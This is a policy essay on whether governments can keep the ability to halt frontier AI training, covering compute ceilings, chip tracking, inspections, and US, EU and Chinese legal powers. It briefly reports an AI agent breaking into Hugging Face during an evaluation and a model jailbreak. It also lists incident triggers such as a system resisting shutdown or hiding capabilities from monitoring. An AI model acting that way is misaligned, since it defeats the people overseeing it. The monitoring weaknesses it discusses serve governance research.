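# Whether governments can keep the option to restrain frontier AI development, and what would erode it

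## What it means to keep the option to restrain AI

The option to restrain frontier AI is governments' ability to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI systems if they decide to. These systems, called frontier models, are at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached, and a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them. Some researchers fear that later models could do catastrophic harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, setting off a war between great powers, or escaping human control. Others think these fears are exaggerated, or expect the benefits of fast progress to outweigh the risks. Whether governments could restrain AI is a separate question from whether they should, so someone who opposes restraint today may still want it to remain possible.

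Restraint can range from slowing the arrival of more capable models, which people now call pacing, to forbidding work on them altogether. Between these, a government might require companies to use certain safety techniques in training, or require some kinds of research to proceed more cautiously than others.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines the option in a way that fits this whole range: if major governments came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks, they would still be able to impose sufficient restrictions. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose governance researchers favour an international halt, but his definition does not assume that anyone should call one.

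Much depends on what counts as "sufficient". A six-month delay might be long enough for software companies to patch the weaknesses that a new model can exploit, but far too short for researchers to learn how to control systems more intelligent than themselves. Barnett sets a demanding standard. He wants governments to be able to prevent the training of any "catastrophically dangerous" model, which includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A system that is excellent at AI research but has no other alarming skill could therefore qualify. Readers who worry only about direct harm will count fewer models as dangerous, and will probably find the option easier to keep than he does.

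### Law, means and will

To use the option, a government needs legal authority, technical means and political will at the same time. Legal authority is the power to order a company to stop and punish it if it carries on. Technical means, such as records of chip sales, inspectors and instruments in data centres, let officials find out who is developing what, and where. Political will is leaders' readiness to give the order and keep it in force when companies, voters and allies object.

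In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) mainly distinguish the political will to restrain AI from the means of doing so, which are law, technology, and institutions such as an agency with a clear chain of command. They argue that governments should build these means before they agree on whether to use them. The separation makes practical sense because political will cannot be built up in advance, whereas a legislature can pass a statute years before it is needed and an agency can keep a register of chips up to date.

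Will and means affect each other. A leader who can tell prohibited work from ordinary business faces a much easier decision than one who can only shut everything down. With enough will, a government can also restrain AI crudely without having prepared. Barnett mentions that, as a last resort, states could power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would work without sophisticated monitoring, but people would lose everything they use existing AI systems for. So it seems better to ask how much disruption restraint would cause, which preparation can reduce, than whether a government has the option at all.

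### Why restraint aims at training

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its output. Training usually starts with pre-training on general data, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference and does not change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model.

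Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. An H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for AI work, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running continuously at that speed, one chip would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and some developers were already using more than that on a single model in 2025. Because chips differ in speed, people express a data centre's computing power in H100-equivalents.

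Training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. Restraint therefore targets training. Sites with tens of thousands of chips are few, expensive and conspicuous, and they use a lot of electricity. Governments need to watch only these sites to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but once it exists they have to watch every machine that could run a copy, which Barnett thinks may prove prohibitively difficult. He adds that the sharp difference between training and inference reflects how AI is currently built and might blur.

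Governments might have to restrict more than training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training as three separate capacities. Which of them a government needs depends on what developers have already built, because a limit on new training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

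### The regime in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, published in November 2025, sets out in detail what full restraint would involve. It would prevent anyone, possibly for decades, from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They describe many of their numbers as guesses. The treaty is among the most demanding policies proposed, which makes it a useful specification, because a government with everything it requires could also impose most milder restrictions.

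The draft's central rule would have states forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling and had published the weights of many of them. States could no longer stop people from using those published models, but they could still stop large efforts to improve them.

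The main ceiling is below the amount of training compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a buffer, since better methods extract more capability from the same compute. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas its compute is comparatively easy to define and measure. The ceiling therefore relies on compute remaining a reasonable proxy for danger, and on an authority that can lower the ceiling when it no longer is.

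A ceiling alone would be only a promise, so the draft adds a rule about hardware. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be registered within 120 days and housed in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues suggest that the authority might later have to lower this threshold to 8. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

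The figure of 16 is based on how long training would take. On optimistic but realistic assumptions (8-bit precision and half the theoretical speed), 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could therefore do the small training runs that the draft permits anyway, but the forbidden ones would be impractically slow. Ten thousand H100s at the same efficiency would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in little more than a day.

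The rule depends on authorities being able to find clusters this small, which its authors acknowledge is difficult. They think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect that finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. Their own limit is 16 chips, so they hope to make up for the difficulty with sales records, whistleblowers and police work.

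Registration covers chips that already exist. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and states would announce every later transfer at least 14 days ahead. This tracking relies on the most advanced chips continuing to come from very few plants, as they do now. It looks like the sturdiest part of the scheme, at least as long as no state secretly builds its own supply chain.

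Inspectors would also monitor how chips are used, since a chip's location does not reveal what it is doing. They would combine a permanent presence on site with tamper-proof cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms inside the chips, and reruns of jobs that operators have declared. The draft relies on the fact that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A site with deliberately slow cables can therefore run models for customers but cannot train a large one. Where no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

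Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of each of these tools. They gave high marks to inspections, data-centre controls and tracking shipments through manufacturers. They gave low marks to monitoring through mechanisms inside the chips and monitoring through software, which in their scheme means that neither has even a working prototype. A regime that began soon would therefore rely more on inspectors and physical controls than on monitoring by chips or software.

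Under the draft, people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this by observing that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. Somebody has to make that judgement again for every generation of models since. If newer models do seem able to, the regime must extend to inference, which makes it far more intrusive.

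Even if compute were frozen, researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would become less restrictive at that rate. Their draft would therefore ban or supervise research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread over many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The restriction relies on the number of relevant people being small enough for officials to interview them and track their employment. The top companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps some hundreds are critical. A large secret programme would probably attract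 notice, but the plan may be weakest against a few people with ordinary computers and a new idea, who might go undetected, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's commentary.

The last part is mutual verification, because the rest would not last long if each side suspected the other of cheating. The United States and China would form the initial governing council, each with a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run above 10²² FLOP, states could call for inspections of suspicious sites, and intelligence agencies would keep using their own satellites and informants. All of this depends on two rivals being willing to let each other into sensitive buildings. Scher and colleagues think their regime would have been technically sufficient at the time of writing, but they say the political will for it did not exist.

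They also list the treaty's drawbacks: the lost benefits of more capable AI, the loss of the American lead, secrets leaked through inspections, losses for industry and investors, and some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower has good reason not to support the treaty, but might still want governments to be able to adopt parts of it.

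### The capacity to halt and the halt itself

A government could have the registers, inspectors and statutes needed to restrain AI without forbidding anything. Barnett and Scher call this capacity an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping dangerous AI projects on demand. It can have several settings, which differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers, and they wonder whether a first version might work only inside the United States. They call the moratorium itself a Halt. They want a Halt eventually, but they mainly ask that humanity keep the ability to call one, and they hope people who do not share their fears will support this too. A working Off Switch would also help, for example, against terrorists who want to misuse a model.

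Critics can reply that people will be tempted to use the capacity to restrain AI once it exists. A government might call a halt on a false alarm, or use its inspection powers against companies and citizens it dislikes. Barnett and Scher grant that false alarms could be costly and that the switch carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they think careful design and multilateral enforcement can mitigate. This is still largely a hope, because they list the switch's detailed design and its protection against illegitimate use among the questions that still need research.

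Keeping the option to restrain AI is also not entirely separate from using it. A government can maintain a register of chips without restraining anyone. But a limit on research works only while it is in force, and it can't undo earlier discoveries. Even a government that prepares diligently will therefore lose some of the option unless it restrains a little in advance.

### Lighter forms of restraint at home

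MIRI's draft begins with an agreement between great powers, but a government could also begin with its own companies. The most concrete recent ideas for doing this are in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Just before that, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. Most would regulate how a company divides its compute among different purposes, without limiting the size of any single training run.

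The simplest measure would require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Frontier training would stop, and any chips they could not use this way would sit idle, but companies would still earn money from existing models. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data early and store it, and their engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

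A more durable version would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other firms' AI, since a friendly customer could otherwise do their development for them.

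The requirement to publish means that officials need not police the boundary between safety and capability research. A simpler rule would probably fail because officials could hardly police that boundary when much research improves both and companies know far more about it than any regulator. Under the proposal, a company that passed off capability research as safety research would bear its full cost and share the results with every competitor. The research would be less relevant, though, because companies will keep their best code out of experiments that they must publish. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do no great harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would allow some exceptions to publication and raise the share once the rules seemed to work.

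The AI Futures Project also describes a rule on which models may take part in AI research, but in the long run it prefers a ceiling on assessed risk. Independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate how likely each company's work over the coming period is to end in an irreversible takeover by AI, and the company would have to stay below a set level, such as 1% a month. The group calls this example figure enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. Yet it thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve once AI begins to improve itself quickly.

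Unlike a fixed minimum share of compute, a risk ceiling rewards a company for choosing a slower and safer design. But the ceiling depends on judgement at every point. Companies will press the assessors for lenient estimates, and an administration could use strict ones to punish a firm it dislikes. A minimum share applies to every company equally and leaves much less to argue about. For a government that does not fully trust its future officials, that may matter more than rewarding safer designs.

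These domestic measures need far less groundwork than a treaty. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require a pause with almost no preparation. But the measures bind only American companies, and the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed around six months. The later estimate may be longer largely because it assumes that Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models and methods and would slow down without new ones. By either estimate, a purely domestic option would run out fairly soon, and Barnett concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires verification between states.

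### What an unused option is worth

The capacity to restrain AI may be worth paying for even if it is never used, because of a problem David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and change is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma seems to fit frontier AI rather well, as Barnett argues that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. Governments can regulate early on poor evidence, or wait for better evidence and accept that it may come too late. Keeping the option open is a compromise in which society spends money now so that it can act later.

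Economists had by then worked out why such flexibility is valuable. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Henry in the same year studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. A country that builds on the land cannot go back if it later learns that the land was precious, but a country that preserves it can still build if the land turns out to be worth little. Keeping the choice open therefore deserves some extra weight, called quasi-option value. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and says that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility, and an opportunity to learn more.

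The analogy with AI is imperfect because the option to restrain AI decays unless somebody maintains it, whereas a wilderness only has to be left alone. Barnett lists fifteen ways the option could be lost. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead. AI also differs here, because much of what people know about its dangers comes from building and studying models. This weakens the argument for halting now, since a halt would slow some of the learning that is supposed to guide the decision. The argument for preparing is much less affected, because a register of chips doesn't stop anyone from learning.

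Some invented numbers illustrate how these considerations fit together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that restraint will prove warranted, and that successful restraint would then be worth 100 units after subtracting its downsides. Without preparation, governments would have a 30% chance of success. Preparation raises this to 80% but has downsides of 2 units. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units, five times the downsides. Preparation would break even at a 4% chance that restraint proves warranted (0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2), so on these numbers it would be worthwhile even for someone who is 95% sure that restraint will never be needed.

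The calculation should also include the critics' worry about misuse. If the new powers carry a 5% chance of serious misuse, and that misuse would cause a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 5 units. The net gain falls to 10 − 2 − 5 = 3, and the break-even chance rises from 4% to 14%. An 8% chance of misuse would eliminate the gain. A smaller effect on feasibility would also eliminate it, even with the chance of misuse still at 5%. If preparation raised the chance of success only from 30% to 50%, the net result would be 4 − 2 − 5 = −3.

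Barnett stresses that the measures he recommends would impose a relatively small burden today. In the example, that burden affects the result least. The result depends mainly on how much preparation improves the chance of success and how far one trusts governments with the powers that preparation gives them.

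## Whether governments have the legal power to order a stop

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to switch off two frontier models, and the public lost access to both for more than two weeks. Officials can therefore stop the sale of a finished model quickly, at least when the company cooperates. Their power over training is much more doubtful. Two bills in Congress would expand that power, one far more than the other.

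### The export-control order of June 2026

The episode began when an Amazon researcher reported an apparent jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, who feared that attackers could use it for hacking. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

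Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. The list included major American firms and government agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

The order relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which require licences for exports of certain civilian technology with military uses. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic seems to have understood the order as treating a foreigner's use of a model in the same way, as a release of controlled know-how. Reddie calls it debatable whether existing law supports this, since the weights never left American servers and only access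 to the model crossed a border. Hoefer points out that the rules cover the release of a file or a dataset but are hard to apply to a service that answers prompts in real time. The controls ended within three weeks, so the episode did little to settle whether the law supports such an order.

The order had a much wider effect than its terms required. It did not forbid Americans to use the models, and a company that could check users' nationality could have kept serving them. Companies now have a good reason to build such checks, so the same order might have a much smaller effect next time.

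It also left Anthropic free to train a successor, and its American staff free to use the models internally. It would probably have restricted foreign staff if Lutnick had not expressly exempted them. A government that applied the deemed-export theory strictly could therefore disrupt training at a company with many foreign researchers. But this would be an indirect way to stop a training run, and the company's American employees could continue it.

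Another gap in export law concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The regulations generally do not cover software that its maker has published without restriction, so officials could block a company that keeps its weights private but would have little power over one that gives them away.

### Other powers under existing American law

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era survey, examined whether the government could track and license AI chips, training and the release of models without new legislation. It concluded that the government could not, although several old statutes could each authorize part of this. The most promising were the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer-protection powers of the Federal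 Trade Commission (FTC).

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, comes closest to covering AI training. It authorises the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met its licensing conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work over a dangerous model. The institute considered this unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act to increase production, never to prevent it.

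The same Act offers a gentler option that may matter more. If the president approves, companies can make voluntary agreements for national defence, and they gain protection from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The institute mentions agreements to pause or to set how fast training runs grow. Such an agreement seemed more plausible in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported slower development. But it would need the president's approval, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed their calls within two days.

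Powers like these can also be revoked or expire. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on large training runs, their security and their safety tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Act lasts only while Congress keeps renewing it, and the 2019 renewal was for six years.

A company fighting a stop order in court would probably start by arguing that Congress never authorised it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without legislation, even during a war. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. A general halt to frontier AI would surely count as such a matter, though an order against a single model for a few weeks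 might not.

The company could also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that code is speech and that a licence requirement restrains it in advance. The encryption disputes of the 1990s did not clearly settle that the government can control intangible code, although Hoefer thinks they did. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found the licensing of encryption source code unconstitutional, but the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. A limit on training compute may be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because it is harder to describe running a data centre as speech. Companies could still demand a hearing, or compensation for idle property. A new statute would answer the first argument, about authorisation, but judges would still have to weigh the others.

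### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers an operator that offers such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would have to revisit both definitions every year.

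Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event would count:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
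- it conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order a response proportionate to the danger, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. When writing its rules, it would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow the system or disable one capability, then suspend the system, and shut it down only in the worst case. Hospitals or utilities that depended on the system could move to a backup or an earlier version.

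Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from its system in 25 days. The largest developers could keep defying the order for longer, but the Attorney General could also sue for a court order.

The bill is poorly suited to the event that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal evaluation with an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

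The department might get around the first obstacle. OpenAI sells other large models, so officials could argue that it is a covered company whichever of its systems is involved, or they could amend that definition. The exclusion for testing is harder to avoid, because the power to update definitions does not cover the definition of an incident. Officials could reply that an agent that attacks an outside company is no longer within the test. Judges might agree, but it would be safer for Congress to write this into the bill.

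Even with that repair, the Act would do little about training. Its definition of a covered system appears to assume that the system already exists, and the required controls deal mainly with running the system and giving people access to it. The department would also have to wait for an incident, so it could not stop a company from training a model merely because officials had good reason to expect it to be dangerous.

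### The FRONTIER Act

A second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, goes much further in this respect. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed it, the government would have explicit power to interrupt a training run.

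The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they find such a risk.

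An emergency order could be based on a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would also carry criminal liability.

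This design suits an emergency at one company better than a long national halt. To keep a single developer's model suspended for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals, each open to challenge. The Secretary would have to do the same for every other developer. The evidence would also have to concern particular models, so a general worry that AI is advancing too fast to control would probably not be enough.

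The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises a related gap. Companies would have to report events such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed, but the Secretary could act only on a much larger danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

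The bill's coverage threshold could also become too high. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and officials could raise this figure but not lower it. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the emergency power would not cover a model trained with that little compute.

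According to Trahan's summary, the bill would also limit federal power by making the new procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration would find it hard to repeat the June order on that ground, although it might still cite a different national-security reason. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, companies could also dispute Homeland Security's authority to shut down a system over the kind of danger reserved to Commerce.

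Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted a vote before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

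Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far stricter bill in September that would permanently ban the development of "superintelligence". WLRN reports that it would cover systems able to match or exceed human cognitive performance, a lower threshold than in MIRI's draft. To enforce the ban, officials would have to judge a model's capabilities before it is trained. Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute instead because such judgments are difficult.

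### Powers in Europe and China, and the White House accord

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

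These powers do not clearly extend to training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the European market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission does get early notice, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It might also slow a company's next project by demanding expensive changes to a model already on sale. But it would probably have no power over an American company that trained a model in the United States and used it only internally.

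China's published rules have a similar boundary. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and registration for services that could influence public opinion, and let regulators suspend a service. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

In practice, the Chinese government can probably order much more than these rules provide for. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin, and its owners had little prospect of overturning the decision in court. A Chinese AI company would likely obey an order to stop training. It is harder to say whether leaders would give that order, and whether anyone abroad could confirm that the company had complied.

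The American government has also turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Auditors might notice a danger before officials do, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that carried on anyway would break no law.

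### How legal power could shrink

Congress could weaken governments' legal power over AI by forbidding states to regulate it (called preemption) while putting little in place of their rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the Trump administration tried to limit those laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

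An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. But lawsuits and political pressure can weaken or block state AI legislation without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", the same outlet reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

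The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would impose federal duties instead, but states could not add to them if they proved too weak. In November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, though she had not yet released the new text.

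Industry has a reasonable case for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting requirements are especially costly for small companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the failed Utah bill, objected to an earlier proposal to freeze state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

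The state laws in dispute matter to the option to restrain AI mainly because they produce information and let states act when Congress does not. No state could use them to halt frontier development across the country. Congress could undo preemption later, but it would need majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature, and getting these may take longer than an emergency allows.

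A court defeat could be hard to reverse. Congress could rewrite a statute that judges said did not authorise a stop, but if they ruled that the Constitution forbade one, the government would need a later court to overrule the decision or a constitutional amendment. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so relying on a broad reading of an old statute has become riskier. An administration that tried to halt all training under the Defense Production Act and lost might leave its successors with less power than if it had never tried.

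A government also needs people who can use its powers well. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the expertise to judge whether a new model gives an adversary much that existing models do not. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about the bill. The bill would have one new office write detailed rules, license verifiers, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. Three sets of those rules would be due within 180 days.

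The Defense Production Act allows agencies to hire experts outside the normal civil service and pay them more. It also provides for a reserve of executives to serve in emergencies, but the Institute for Law & AI found no active units. If experienced staff left, a later government could recruit replacements with better pay, but they would need time to learn the work.

### The danger of too much discretion

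Some people oppose these powers because they distrust whoever holds them. Libertarians, including scholars at the Cato Institute, have long warned against open-ended executive authority. Adam Thierer argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show a compelling risk of serious harm. On this view, an official who can shut down a company on a vague claim of danger can also use that power to punish a critic or favour a competitor.

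The June order partly supports this objection. Commerce did not publish its letter, so outsiders knew its scope and reasons mostly at second hand. Anthropic said the reported behaviour was widely available from other models, and at least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. Another report, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fear that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The department had no published standard that anyone could use to check its decision. Export law also exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review.

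Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government could adopt. It could restrict a model only if it substantially adds to what an adversary can already do, which would make restrictions rare, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, which might cover nearly every frontier model. He thinks the case for the broader standard is stronger than its critics admit, because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. The broader standard is also easier for officials to apply, which may push agencies towards it whether or not it is the better choice.

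Supporters of legislation can reply that a statute would reduce the government's discretion. The government already acts against AI companies under laws not written for that purpose, and a new law could specify what justifies an order, how long it lasts and who reviews it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, require an answer within five days, and allow an appeal to a federal court, although the order would stay in force meanwhile. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an order at an expedited hearing, and the order would expire unless renewed.

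This reply is persuasive only if the triggers are precise. Those in the AI Kill Switch Act are not, because a system that pursues an unintended goal, or changes its safety settings without permission, can count as a loss of control even if nothing serious follows. Current models misbehave in minor ways often enough that a hostile administration could probably find an incident at any large developer. The administration would still have to choose a proportionate response and defend it in court, but by then the company might have lost weeks of business.

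The FRONTIER Act is much harder to abuse, but for the same reason it may allow action only when it is too late. A graduated law could ease this conflict by setting a low bar for modest orders, such as an order to close a known security gap within a month, and a high bar for orders to suspend training.

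## Knowing where the chips are and who makes them

A government with the legal power to stop training also has to know where training could happen, or a developer can continue at a site officials don't know about. Officials would have to find the chips that companies have already sold and track new ones as they leave the factory. Tracking new chips is much easier, because only a handful of companies can make them, while millions of older ones are already in use around the world.

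### How many chips exist, and who owns them

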